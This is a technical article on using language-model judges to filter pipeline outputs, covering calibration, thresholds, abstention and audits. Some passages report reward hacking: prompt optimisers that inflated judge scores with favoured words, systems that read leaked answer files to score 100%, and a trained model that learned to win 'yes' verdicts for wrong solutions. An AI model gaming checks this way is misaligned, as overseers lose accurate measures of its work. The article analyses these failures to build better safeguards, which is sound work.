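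Kumar and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to false complaints. The models fixed similar numbers of requirements under every kind of feedback, but the number they broke varied widely. When it wrote its comments as free text, even the informed judge complained about 52% of the requirements that a response already met. Passing on only the uninformed judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8, but the output was still worse than before revision.

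This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Kumar and colleagues noticed the pattern after their original prediction failed, and each follow-up test compared only three kinds of feedback. When they asked the judge whether the response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good, the share of already-met requirements that drew false complaints fell from 55% to 41%, but the final scores did not improve.

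Revising arithmetic solutions was risky even without false complaints. Models that were only told to revise broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a response by rereading the instruction, but has nothing similar to check a finished calculation against. A runtime filter would do less of this damage because it sends back only rejected outputs, whereas these models revised everything.

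A similar difference between judges appeared in a system that answers questions about road crashes by writing database queries. In *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), comments from an ordinary judge led the system to repair two of 300 answers and break two others. A judge with background knowledge to check against led it to repair eight and break one, which raised accuracy from 80.7% to 83.0%. More elaborate loops were not better. One that combined the ordinary judge with rule checks and a vote among five candidates repaired six answers and broke 23, and accuracy fell to 75.0%. The researchers also point out that the judge had accepted many wrong answers, so these never entered the loop and revision could not correct them.

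### Whether the generator can use the feedback

Perfectly accurate comments don't guarantee a good revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or a required word in a given position. A program reported every violation after each draft, and the models could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus did so in only 69.0% and the small Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%.

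When Llama 3.1 8B and three other small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the others, so better first drafts do not explain these gaps. In failed attempts, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word, after which it was much less likely to succeed. A pipeline can easily detect such a repeat and end the loop or send the item to a person. Deleting the earlier conversation helped some models stop repeating themselves but did not reliably improve the final result.

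Kumar and colleagues had small models revise their own outputs, and the newest models follow exact feedback far better. Accurate comments could therefore be more useful to newer models. False comments might also do more harm, since a model that follows instructions closely may follow wrong ones too, but neither study tested this.

Other studies disagree about how much is left to gain after the first revision. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models told only whether their answer was right or wrong scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher than models that reflected on their answers without being told. Other revision methods, run for up to five passes, added almost no new information after the first. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), by contrast, found that repeated self-criticism continued to correct wrong answers over several rounds while spoiling few correct ones, and that explicit criticism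 was especially useful for weaker models.

Revision may also be no better than starting again. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), language models write programs that construct formulas for numerical simulation, and an external program checks them. After a failed proposal, the checker accepted 20 of 42 revised proposals (48%) and 25 of 55 fresh ones (45%). Feedback on earlier proposals did seem to help in general, since the checker accepted 55% of programs when the model received full measurements of previous attempts and 17% when it received no record of them. These samples are small, but a team can easily run the same comparison on its own rejected outputs by sending half for revision and half for a fresh attempt, then checking the accepted outputs from both groups against human labels.

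### Loops in extraction pipelines

Extraction looks like a favourable case for revision, because the source is available and many fields have one correct value. *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* tested a grader on contracts labelled by legal experts. The grader received the document, the list of fields and the first model's extracted values. It returned a score and, where it flagged an error, a corrected value. The grader's values matched the experts' labels 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model. The difference was larger on hard cases, 76.6% against 61.1%.

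The grader agreed with the first model on 86.3% of values and disagreed on 13.7%. Since its net gain was 7.2 points, it can have replaced a correct value with a wrong one for at most about three of every 100 values. The judge in the PET recycling pipeline did much worse, as only about half of its proposed corrections were real fixes. The difference may be partly because more than a quarter of the first model's values were wrong, which gave the grader many errors to find. If the first model were more accurate, the grader would have fewer errors to correct and could spoil more correct values.

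The researchers then added a retry that did not depend on the grader's verdict. The system asked again only for fields that the first attempt had left empty, and the new prompt included the values already found. One retry raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another. Retrying only empty fields can't damage a value that is already correct, but it can fill a field that should have stayed empty.

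*DTScribe* let the judge control the retries. Its judge scored each of 21 descriptions of a digital twin from 1 to 5. The system kept those that scored at least 4 and tried up to twice more to improve the rest. Average accuracy across six models and five documents rose from 85.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy here measures only whether the system correctly reported that a document contained a type of information, not whether the description was right. The loop nearly tripled the running time, almost entirely because the extraction step took about ten times as long.

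A different loop in the same system achieved much more. After extraction, a language model converts the descriptions into a formal model of the digital twin, and a rule-based program checks it for errors such as references to undefined parts. The system inserts each error message beside the faulty line and asks the language model to fix it. Up to four retries raised the share of valid formal models by 39.6 percentage points for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, but by only 4.4 points for a 3-billion-parameter language model. The program's messages are exact and point to a specific line, unlike a judge's view that a description lacks detail.

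However, a formal model can be valid and still leave out most of what it should contain. *DTScribe* also tested extracting the information in small groups from retrieved passages. On one paper, this reduced gpt-oss-20b's extraction accuracy from 96.2% to 41.7%, because gpt-oss-20b reported much of the information as missing. Yet the share of formal models that were valid on the first attempt rose from 28% to 88%, because they had less to describe and so fewer chances for error. Choosing between the two methods by pass rate alone would have favored the less accurate one.

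### Tuning the prompt until more outputs pass

Developers often try several versions of the generator's prompt, or have another language model write them, and keep the one with the highest pass rate. The pass rate, (1 − *d*)*t* + *df*, can rise because the generator makes fewer mistakes (*d* falls) or because the judge accepts more of both the correct and the faulty outputs (*t* and *f* rise). The table compares two hypothetical new prompts with the earlier example.

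| | Base defect rate | True accept rate | False accept rate | Pass rate | Residual defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 10% | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 3.4% |
| Prompt that halves the errors | 5% | 95% | 30% | 91.8% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that makes outputs more convincing | 10% | 99% | 80% | 97.1% | 8.2% |

A search for the highest pass rate would choose the third prompt, which more than doubles the residual defect rate. Its 97.1% pass rate shows that the judge's error rates have changed, because even a perfect generator would have a pass rate of only 95% if the judge still accepted 95% of correct outputs. A smaller rise would not reveal such a change, so the team would have to measure *t* and *f* again on human-labelled outputs from the new prompt.

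Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes this problem in production systems that review contracts and check legal compliance. For each clause, the system had to decide whether there was a violation and explain why. A judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's, and a second language model repeatedly rewrote the system's prompt to raise its score. The judge favoured certain standard terms, and the second model exploited this by changing the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed introduction full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying violations.

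The optimiser did this without access to the judge's instructions. Adding a few words the judge favoured raised the score more easily than improving the legal analysis, so a search guided by the score found that change first. Mistakes in the reference labels can also mislead an optimiser. In another of Wahi's cases, the reference data wrongly labelled a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the omission, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

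Revising a single output can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Wahi's system uses a language model to review each proposed prompt change and allows up to three attempts, keeping the reviewer's objections in the conversation. Wahi acknowledges that a change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may just be tailored to satisfy the reviewer. The same applies to an extracted record or a written answer that passes after several rounds of comments, which is another reason to check late acceptances separately.

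### Keeping the score honest

In a separate task, Wahi tried to improve a judge that rated software quality, with limited success. Four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions did not improve its agreement with the reference scores, but agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. The reference scores are a weakness because people provided only 15 of the 54, and a model calibrated on those 15 supplied the rest.

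Testing the new prompt on cases the optimiser has not seen guards against memorised answers. On Wahi's largest set, 100 contracts, one round of tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. But if the same judge grades both groups, a prompt that exploits the judge's biases will raise the pass rate on both. The held-out cases therefore need human labels or some other check that the optimiser can't influence.

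Wahi mainly recommends letting ordinary code overrule the language model. Before a prompt change takes effect, a program checks that it is small, that it does not tell the system to read files, and that the output format still works. The system then runs the new prompt and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. Over about 50 rounds of tuning, these controls stopped or reversed 13 changes, including six that the reviewing model had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. However, reversing changes only when the pass rate falls will not catch a change that raises the rate by exploiting the judge's errors.

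Wahi also adds a test case that no system can pass without seeing the expected answers. The idea came from a faulty case that required the system to report a full stop as a serious violation. Some runs still scored 100% on the set because the systems had found a file containing the expected answers. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. An impossible case is a simple way to detect leaked answers, but it wouldn't reveal that a prompt merely uses words the judge scores highly.

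These observations come from one team using one family of models, mostly on sets of fewer than 20 cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur. The same pattern appeared in experiments that trained the generator against a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluating model answered "yes" to questions about its solutions. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the training problems prevented the collapse.

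## Setting thresholds, abstaining and handling missing verdicts

If a judge returns a score, raising the threshold for passing blocks more defective outputs but also more good ones, so both the false and true accept rates fall. No default, such as LiteLLM's 80 out of 100, can suit every pipeline, because the best threshold depends on how often outputs with a given score are defective and on how much harm each kind of error does.

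### From a score to a chance of error

A judge's score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are acceptable, so that 90% of the outputs scored 90 out of 100 are acceptable. Language models seldom meet this standard without adjustment. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six open-weight models' confidence in their own outputs with their actual error rates on eight datasets of extraction, question answering and classification. Average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models tended to be most overconfident where they were most often wrong. A judge that scores another model's work may do better, but a team should check before reading a score of 90 as a 10% chance of a defect.

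To calibrate a judge, the developer has people label a sample of outputs, called the calibration set, and then calculates what share of the outputs at each score are defective. The result applies only to the generator that produced the sample, because outputs with the same score are defective more often when the generator makes more mistakes.

### What each kind of error costs

Calibration gives *q*, the chance that an output with a given score is defective. Call the cost of a false accept C_accept and the cost of a false reject C_reject. Delivering the output then costs *q* × C_accept on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − *q*) × C_reject. Delivery is cheaper when:

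*q* < C_reject / (C_reject + C_accept)

If a delivered defect does 20 times as much harm as a lost good output, the cut-off is 1/21, or 4.8%.

The table applies this rule to the running example of 10,000 records, 1,000 of them defective, using invented calibration results. A threshold of 80 gives the accept rates used so far, 95% for good records and 30% for defective ones. The last two columns show the results of passing every record in a given row and the rows above it, with costs of 1 and 20.

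| Score | Records | Defective | Share defective | Residual defect rate | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 6,000 | 60 | 1% | 1.0% | 4,260 |
| 90–94 | 1,800 | 72 | 4% | 1.7% | 3,972 |
| 80–89 | 1,050 | 168 | 16% | 3.4% | 6,450 |
| 50–79 | 650 | 300 | 46% | 6.3% | 12,100 |
| Below 50 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10.0% | 20,000 |

The best threshold is 90, because records just above it are defective 4% of the time, which is under the 4.8% cut-off, and records just below it 16% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 80 saves 882 good records but delivers 168 more defects, which do as much harm as losing 3,360 good records. The residual defect rate at 80 is still only 3.4% because it is an average over all accepted records, most of which have much higher scores.

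The rule changes if a person can review uncertain records. Suppose a review costs half as much as losing a good record, and the reviewer is always right. Review then costs less than delivering a record when *q* is above 0.5/20, or 2.5%, and less than dropping it when *q* is below 50%. The pipeline should deliver records that score at least 95 and drop those below 50. The judge abstains on the 3,500 in between, which go to the reviewer. The total cost, including the reviewer's time, falls from 3,972 to 3,050. Kotte traces the theory behind such rules to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow.

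### One attempt or several

Retries also change how much harm a false reject does. Iyengar measured this on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. An AI agent had written many candidate fixes for each issue, and a language model estimated the probability that each fix was correct. With one fix per issue and no filter, the agent resolved 32.5% of the issues. With a filter that blocked fixes whose estimated probability was below 0.5, it resolved 25.1%, because the filter discarded nearly a quarter of the correct fixes.

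The filter could only lower the success rate here, because the benchmark counts wrong fixes and missing fixes both as failures. Under the cost rule, C_accept is zero, so the cut-off is 100% and the agent should submit everything. A company that would install the fix without further tests has a high C_accept and might prefer the filter despite the lower success rate.

When a system generates several candidate fixes instead of one, rejecting a correct fix does less harm because another may pass, but accepting a wrong fix does more harm because the system may submit it instead of a correct one. Iyengar's planning method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. Compared with the best setting for each number of attempts, the share of issues resolved was on average 2.62 percentage points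 lower with a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 points lower with no filter.

Calibrating on all issues together can make a filter look more useful for retries than it is. The model gave higher scores to fixes for easy issues, whether or not the fixes were right. A randomly chosen correct fix outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time across all issues, but only 75% when both were for the same issue. The same-issue figure is the relevant one for retries, because the system chooses among fixes for one issue.

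### Selective judging

A calibration table based on a few hundred labels can be wrong by chance. Selective judging allows for this by acting on a verdict only where the labels show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate is below a target. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe the procedure for a judge that decides whether answers to factual questions are correct:

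1. Collect outputs like those the pipeline will produce, with trusted labels.
2. Run the judge on them and record each verdict with a measure of its uncertainty. Badshah and colleagues calculated this from the probabilities the judge gave to "True" and "False", so uncertainty is highest when the two are equal.
3. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts that are certain enough to use and how many of those are wrong.
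4. From the two counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that lets the judge decide the most cases while the upper limit stays within the target.
6. In production, act on verdicts that meet the threshold and send the other outputs to another check or a person.

The upper limit in step 4 usually comes from a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose people check 300 accepted outputs and find no defects. The true defect rate could still be above zero. If it were *R*, the chance of finding no defects in 300 outputs would be (1 − *R*)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of *R* at which this chance falls to 5%:

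*R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 1.0%

With three defects among the 300, the same method gives an upper limit of 2.6%. Low targets need many labels. Even if reviewers find no defects, they have to check 29 accepted outputs to show that the defect rate is below 10%, 299 to show that it is below 1%, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Step 5 can undermine this guarantee. Each upper limit has a 5% chance of being too low, and a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best result is likely to pick one that had few defects by chance. One remedy is to divide the 5% among the thresholds. With 20 thresholds, no defects in 300 outputs then gives an upper limit of 2.0% instead of 1.0%. Kotte instead starts with the strictest threshold, moves down in a fixed order and stops at the first one that fails, which keeps the overall risk at 5% without dividing it. The strictest threshold must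 still accept enough outputs to test. With a 10% target, it would fail if it accepted only 20 outputs, even if all of them were correct.

### Error rates and the share judged

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied selective judging to comparisons, where the judge picks the better of two responses. Each comparison went first to a cheap judge, such as Mistral-7B, and then to a stronger one only if the first judge's confidence was too low. The target was at least 80% agreement with people. On a subset of Chatbot Arena, a collection of user votes on chatbots' responses, the judges decided almost 80% of the comparisons and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement on the same subset when it had to decide every case.

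Badshah and colleagues sent uncertain cases to a web search instead of a stronger model. The judge reassessed each answer with the top three search results and abstained if it was still unsure. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers. Each dataset had 2,000 questions, half of them for calibration, and the figures are averages over 100 random splits.

| Dataset | Wrong verdicts, 10% target | Share judged, 10% target | Wrong verdicts, 20% target | Share judged, 20% target |
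|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 8% | 63% | 16% | 100% |
| PopQA | 9% | 87% | 12% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 5% | 2% | 18% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 4% | 18% | 74% |

The error rate stayed within the target on all four datasets, but with a 10% target, the judge decided almost no cases on two of them. With a 5% target, it decided 12% of TriviaQA cases and almost none on the other three datasets. Without the web search, it would have decided far fewer cases at the 20% target, only 5% on HotpotQA and 3% on PopQA.

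These results are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because an average within the target does not show how often individual calibrations missed it, and the main experiments searched many pairs of thresholds without the correction described above. Badshah and colleagues also tested a version with the correction.

More labels let the judge decide more cases, but the gains shrink. On TriviaQA with a 10% target, it decided 38% of cases with 200 labelled questions, 63% with 1,000 and 66% with 1,500.

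Step 3 needs a change for a runtime filter. Badshah and colleagues limit the combined rate of false accepts and false rejects, which has the same weakness as measuring overall agreement. If a judge accepts 500 outputs, rejects 500 and makes 100 mistakes, all of them false accepts, its error rate is 10% but 20% of the delivered outputs are defective. The developer should therefore count only the accepted outputs and how many of them are defective, so that the upper limit applies to the residual defect rate. A separate count can cover false rejects.

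### Filters inside databases

Database systems that use language models to filter records have a similar problem. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) presents BARGAIN, a method for systems that run a cheap model on every record and check only a sample with an expensive one. A user might require that at least 90% of the records returned are ones the expensive model would have selected. BARGAIN starts with a high threshold on the cheap model's score and samples enough records above it to test whether they meet the target. It then lowers the threshold until a test fails, so it makes few calls to the expensive model on records far below the final threshold.

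Some earlier methods often returned sets that were less than 65% correct when the target was 90%. The guarantee of another, SUPG, holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. In some tests, SUPG missed the target more than 75% of the time, although the user had allowed a 10% chance of failure. BARGAIN's guarantee also holds for small samples, and it found up to 118% more of the relevant records than SUPG for the same precision target. BARGAIN does not need calibrated scores, but it will find few of the relevant records if the scores don't separate them well from the rest.

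The guarantee covers agreement with the expensive model, which can also be wrong. For example, 9% of the delivered records could be defective if that model would reject 5% of them and wrongly approve another 4%. To guarantee a limit on actual defects, a team would have to use human labels instead of the expensive model's answers.

### Targets that no threshold can reach

Some targets are impossible without withholding many outputs. The best conceivable filter would withhold only defective outputs. If the base defect rate is *d* and the filter withholds a share *A* of all outputs, the defect rate among the rest is (*d* − *A*) / (1 − *A*). For this to meet the target, *A* must be at least:

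minimum share withheld = (*d* − target) / (1 − target)

In Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% when extracting names from text. Even a perfect filter would have to withhold 15.6% of the model's outputs to reduce the error rate among accepted outputs to 10%. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error rate of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

Real filters have to withhold more because their scores don't separate good and bad outputs perfectly. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error target, with targets of up to 20%. The best statistical method found a threshold that met the target with the required confidence in only 80 of them. All 80 stayed within their targets on new data from the same dataset. Methods that set thresholds by trial and error reached low error rates only by withholding 85% to 87% of outputs, and they offered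 no statistical guarantee.

The main success was extracting structured records in JSON. The average error was 3.3%, already below the target, so no outputs had to be withheld. But records with some correct fields received partial credit. If each record had 12 fields, like those in the PET database, an average error of 3.3% could mean that 40% of the records had one wrong field. A team that needs entirely correct records should count any record with a wrong field as defective, which would make the target much harder to reach.

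The best score to threshold depends on the task. For JSON extraction, a score based on the probabilities of the model's words ranked outputs best. On the other seven datasets, that score was little better than chance, and agreement among ten repeated answers worked better. These scores came from the generator, not a judge, but developers can compare scores for a judge in the same way before calibrating a threshold.

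Confidence can also become less informative when a judge has to pick one output from many. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), Qwen2.5-72B picked the best of several summaries. If more confident choices were always more accurate, the higher of any two confidence thresholds would give better agreement with people. This order was wrong in 14% of threshold comparisons with five summaries and 34% with 20, where random ordering would give 50%. Li and colleagues largely restored the order by making a shortlist and then choosing from it. Kotte's stopping rule stays valid even when the order is wrong, but it may stop early and leave most outputs undecided.

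### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees depend on new outputs resembling the calibration set, so the threshold needs recalibrating when the generator, judge or inputs change. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. Every new dataset had a base error rate of at least 40%, so even a perfect filter would have had to withhold at least a third of the outputs to meet the target.

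Retries can break this assumption even when the models don't change, because outputs accepted on later tries are more often defective. The calibration set should therefore include first and later attempts in the proportions the pipeline produces.

A guarantee for the whole dataset also doesn't cover each group within it, such as the records from unusual sources in the running example. An important group needs its own labels and threshold.

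Finally, the guarantee can be no better than the labels. Badshah and colleagues had a language model label answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. When they instead required an exact match in wording, the share of Natural Questions cases that a 14-billion-parameter judge could decide with a 15% target fell from 56% to zero. The judge's verdicts were the same, but exact matching counted many correct verdicts as mistakes.

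### Checks before the judge

Ordinary code can reject some outputs before the judge sees them, such as records that don't fit the schema or that cite text chunks that don't exist. These checks take little compute and give the same result every time, but they improve the accepted data only to the extent that they catch defects the judge would miss. Suppose code removes 500 of the 1,000 bad records in the running example. If the judge still accepts 30% of the remaining bad records, the number delivered falls from 300 to 150. But if the judge would have rejected all 500 anyway, 300 bad records still get through, and the judge's false accept rate on the records it now sees is 60%. The developer should therefore calibrate the threshold on outputs that have passed the code checks.

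*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that combines a simple length check with a language-model judge. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, decides whether users' requests and an agent's replies fit the agent's job. A program first measures the judge's prompt and rejects it if it exceeds 4,096 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, this removed 2.1%, or about 500, before they reached the judge. The limit keeps response times predictable, but it also rejects long legitimate messages.

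Most of the improvement in the study came from better instructions to the judge. Pal and colleagues compared a general description of the agent with an allowlist, which describes what the agent may do, and a blocklist, which describes what it must refuse. Unlike rules in code, these lists are text in the judge's prompt, so the judge must interpret them. The table gives the errors on 2,000 test messages, 996 of which the judge should have blocked.

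| Judge's instructions | False approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 249 | 37 |
| Allowlist | 99 | 37 |
| Revised allowlist | 47 | 36 |
| Blocklist | 488 | 87 |
| Revised allowlist and blocklist | 20 | 82 |

Pal and colleagues revised the allowlist after examining the judge's mistakes on these messages, so the revised list could have overfit them. When they repeated the process and tested each revision on separate messages, accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%.

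They prefer the revised allowlist alone because it has the highest accuracy. Under the cost rule, the better choice depends on the application. Adding the blocklist prevents 27 false approvals but causes 46 more false blocks, so it is worthwhile if a false approval does more than 1.7 times as much harm as a false block. But about half of the test messages should have been blocked, and the share in production traffic is probably far lower. If only 2% of messages were bad and the judge's error rates stayed the same, a false approval would have to be about 83 times as harmful as a false block to justify the blocklist.

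### How often the verdict is missing

Sometimes the judge gives no usable verdict. The call may time out, the reply may break off or have the wrong format, or the judge may refuse to answer. These failures are rare in some systems and common in others:

- In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), at least 99.99% of a judge's 486,620 replies were in valid JSON.
- In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software could read only about 76% of one judge's verdicts when they were in free text. When the system forced the judges to follow a schema, at least 99.8% were valid.
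- *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) required valid JSON in at least 90% of replies, and seven of 37 candidate judges failed.

A judge that is reliable on one task may fail on another. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models judge code comments in five languages. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, gave unreadable replies to more than 20% of prompts in some settings. Another, a Qwen3 model, returned valid JSON with empty fields in more than 60% of cases in Polish and 80% in Dutch when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, but did not do this with a different prompt. The study found no clear pattern to predict these failures, so developers have to test each combination of language and prompt.

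Refusals can depend on small changes in wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) counts cases in which a judge answers one version of a prompt but refuses another with the same meaning. It records verdicts, refusals and malformed replies separately, which is also sensible in production because refusals and malformed replies need different fixes.

Empty fields are harder to notice than broken replies because they pass a format check. If a judge asked to list errors returns an empty list, a carelessly written program will treat this as "no errors" and accept the output. The fixed format described earlier as a defence against prompt injection also prevents this mistake, because it requires an explicit "accept" or "reject".

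A parsing bug can also turn a clear rejection into an acceptance. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a first run in which a judge seemed to find 190 answers correct and none incorrect, although the model being judged was small and the questions were not easy. The software had misread the verdicts, apparently because the word "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT". The fix was to match whole words and look for "INCORRECT" first. In a runtime filter, this bug would let through every output the judge rejected. Counting the verdicts of each kind is a quick way to notice it.

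### Delivering or withholding without a verdict

When no verdict arrives, the pipeline can deliver the output (fail open) or withhold it (fail closed). LiteLLM's guardrail fails open. It logs the failure but doesn't call the judge again or switch to another one. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead counts a missing verdict as a failure, although no verdicts were missing for its 72,620 judged outputs.

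The cost rule also applies to outputs with missing verdicts. If verdicts go missing at random, these outputs are as likely to be defective as any others from the generator. With costs of 1 and 20, the cut-off is a 4.8% chance of a defect, so a pipeline with a base defect rate of 10% should withhold them and one with a rate of 2% should deliver them.

If verdicts were missing for 24% of the records in the running example, failing open would raise the residual defect rate from 3.4% to 5.1%. Failing closed would leave it at 3.4% but reduce the yield from 88.5% to 67%. During a complete outage, a pipeline that fails open delivers everything the generator produces, including the 10% that is defective.

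However, verdicts probably don't go missing at random. Very long or unusual outputs may be more likely both to cause a failure and to contain a defect. The team can check this by labelling a sample of outputs that got no verdict, and can then use the sample's defect rate in the cost rule. Failing open also gives outsiders another way past the filter, because text that makes the judge's reply unreadable gets an output accepted, just like text that causes the judge to return an accept verdict.

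When the judge returns no verdict, many pipelines can call it again instead of choosing whether to deliver or withhold the output. This is safe, whereas repeating the call after a rejection gives a bad output another chance to pass. Another call may fix a timeout, but if the judge keeps returning empty fields for Dutch text, for example, the pipeline needs a different prompt or judge. A batch job can hold the affected records until the judge works again. A system with a waiting user has to decide within seconds, and if it delivers the output, it should record that the verdict is missing so that someone can check the output later.

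## Auditing accepted and rejected outputs

A filter's pass rate is easy to monitor, but it is a poor guide to quality, as the prompt-tuning example showed. The pipeline in the running example accepts 88.5% of its outputs, and 3.4% of those are defective. Another pipeline could have a generator that is wrong half the time and a judge that accepts 92% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones. It would also accept 88.5% of its outputs, but 48% of those would be defective. To tell the two pipelines apart, someone has to check a sample of outputs against the source.

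### What a review of flagged outputs misses

Teams often have people review only the outputs the judge rejected, since most of the errors seem likely to be there. In the running example, reviewers who checked all 1,150 rejected records would learn how many of the rejections are wrong, but nothing about the 300 bad records the judge accepted. If they calculated the judge's error rates from these records alone, it would seem to reject every bad record and every good one, because they saw only records it had rejected.

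Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that checking only positive results makes a test look better at finding disease, and worse at clearing healthy people, than it is.

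*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains a standard correction by Begg and Greenes, which applies the rate of disease among checked people to unchecked people with the same test result. This works only if doctors have checked some people with negative results, which for a filter means reviewing some accepted outputs. Even then, in the PSA paper's simulations, such corrections were inadequate when the test missed few cases, because the estimate then depended on a handful of people.

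Flags are still useful for deciding what to review first. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) describes an audit of 610 outputs that had passed an automatic numerical check. Five further checks flagged suspicious outputs for review, but the review also covered every unflagged output.

Similarly, a sample of hard cases is useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often they occur. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as invented films. For one type of prompt, 66.7% of its flags were correct in a sample with many hard cases, compared with 95.8% in a representative sample. The samples were small and another language model produced the reference labels, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

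### A random audit with blind reviewers

An audit that can measure both kinds of error has these steps:

1. List every output that the judge assessed in a fixed period, including the rejected ones, with the verdict, the attempt number and the versions of both models.
2. Divide the list into groups, called strata. Accepted and rejected outputs are the minimum, and late attempts or unusual sources may deserve their own.
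3. Draw a set number of outputs at random from each stratum.
4. Mix them, remove the judge's verdicts and comments, and give reviewers the source and a written definition of "acceptable".
5. Have at least two people label each output independently, with "can't tell" as an option, and settle their disagreements.
6. Only then compare the labels with the verdicts.

Hiding the judge's verdict from reviewers matters because a reviewer who knows the judge accepted a record may check it less carefully, and one who has read the judge's objection may adopt it. Either effect would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

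*Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit at Meta. The Dear Algo feature lets users of the social network Threads ask for more or less of a topic in their feed. A judge labels posts as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant to the request, and a strict filter admits only those labelled relevant. The team sampled 90 "relevant", 120 "partly relevant" and 90 "irrelevant" verdicts from 48,876 logged ones, and gave each post to three reviewers who did not see the verdict. Of the posts the judge had called relevant, 94.4% were also relevant in the final human labels (95% interval: 88.8% to 98.9%).

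The three reviewers all agreed on only 118 of the 300 posts. Another reviewer decided 178 of the rest, and the team excluded four for lack of evidence. The final figure so depends heavily on one person's judgement, though relevance is a vaguer standard than whether a record matches its source.

Even for records, reviewers need to define "acceptable" carefully. Bin Javaid and colleagues reviewed 120 corrections proposed by their judge and found that 57 replaced a value with an equally valid one, such as a synonym for a chemical's name. Counting those 57 original values as defective would make the judge look much more accurate than it was.

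Reviewers also make mistakes, and these matter most when defects are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of good records as defective, a residual defect rate of 3.4% will look like 5.3%. Rechecking only the records marked defective removes many of these false alarms but doesn't recover the defects reviewers missed, so it biases the estimate downward. The power-system audit accepted this bias deliberately. Any successful challenge cleared the output, so the audit was more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

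A small sample can miss rare false accepts. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. Two doctoral students who hadn't seen its verdicts labelled 50 random findings, and the judge agreed with them on 48. Both disagreements were false rejects. The researchers then checked every finding the judge had accepted and found one false accept that was not in the random sample.

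### Weighting the sample

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 8,850 accepted records in the running example and 300 of the 1,150 rejected ones. Each accepted record they check represents 29.5 records (8,850/300), and each rejected one represents about 3.83 (1,150/300). Multiplying the counts from each sample by its weight and adding the results gives estimates for all 10,000 records.

| | Found in the sample | Weight | Estimated total |
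|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and good | 290 | 29.5 | 8,555 |
| Accepted and defective | 10 | 29.5 | 295 |
| Rejected and good | 118 | 3.83 | 452 |
| Rejected and defective | 182 | 3.83 | 698 |

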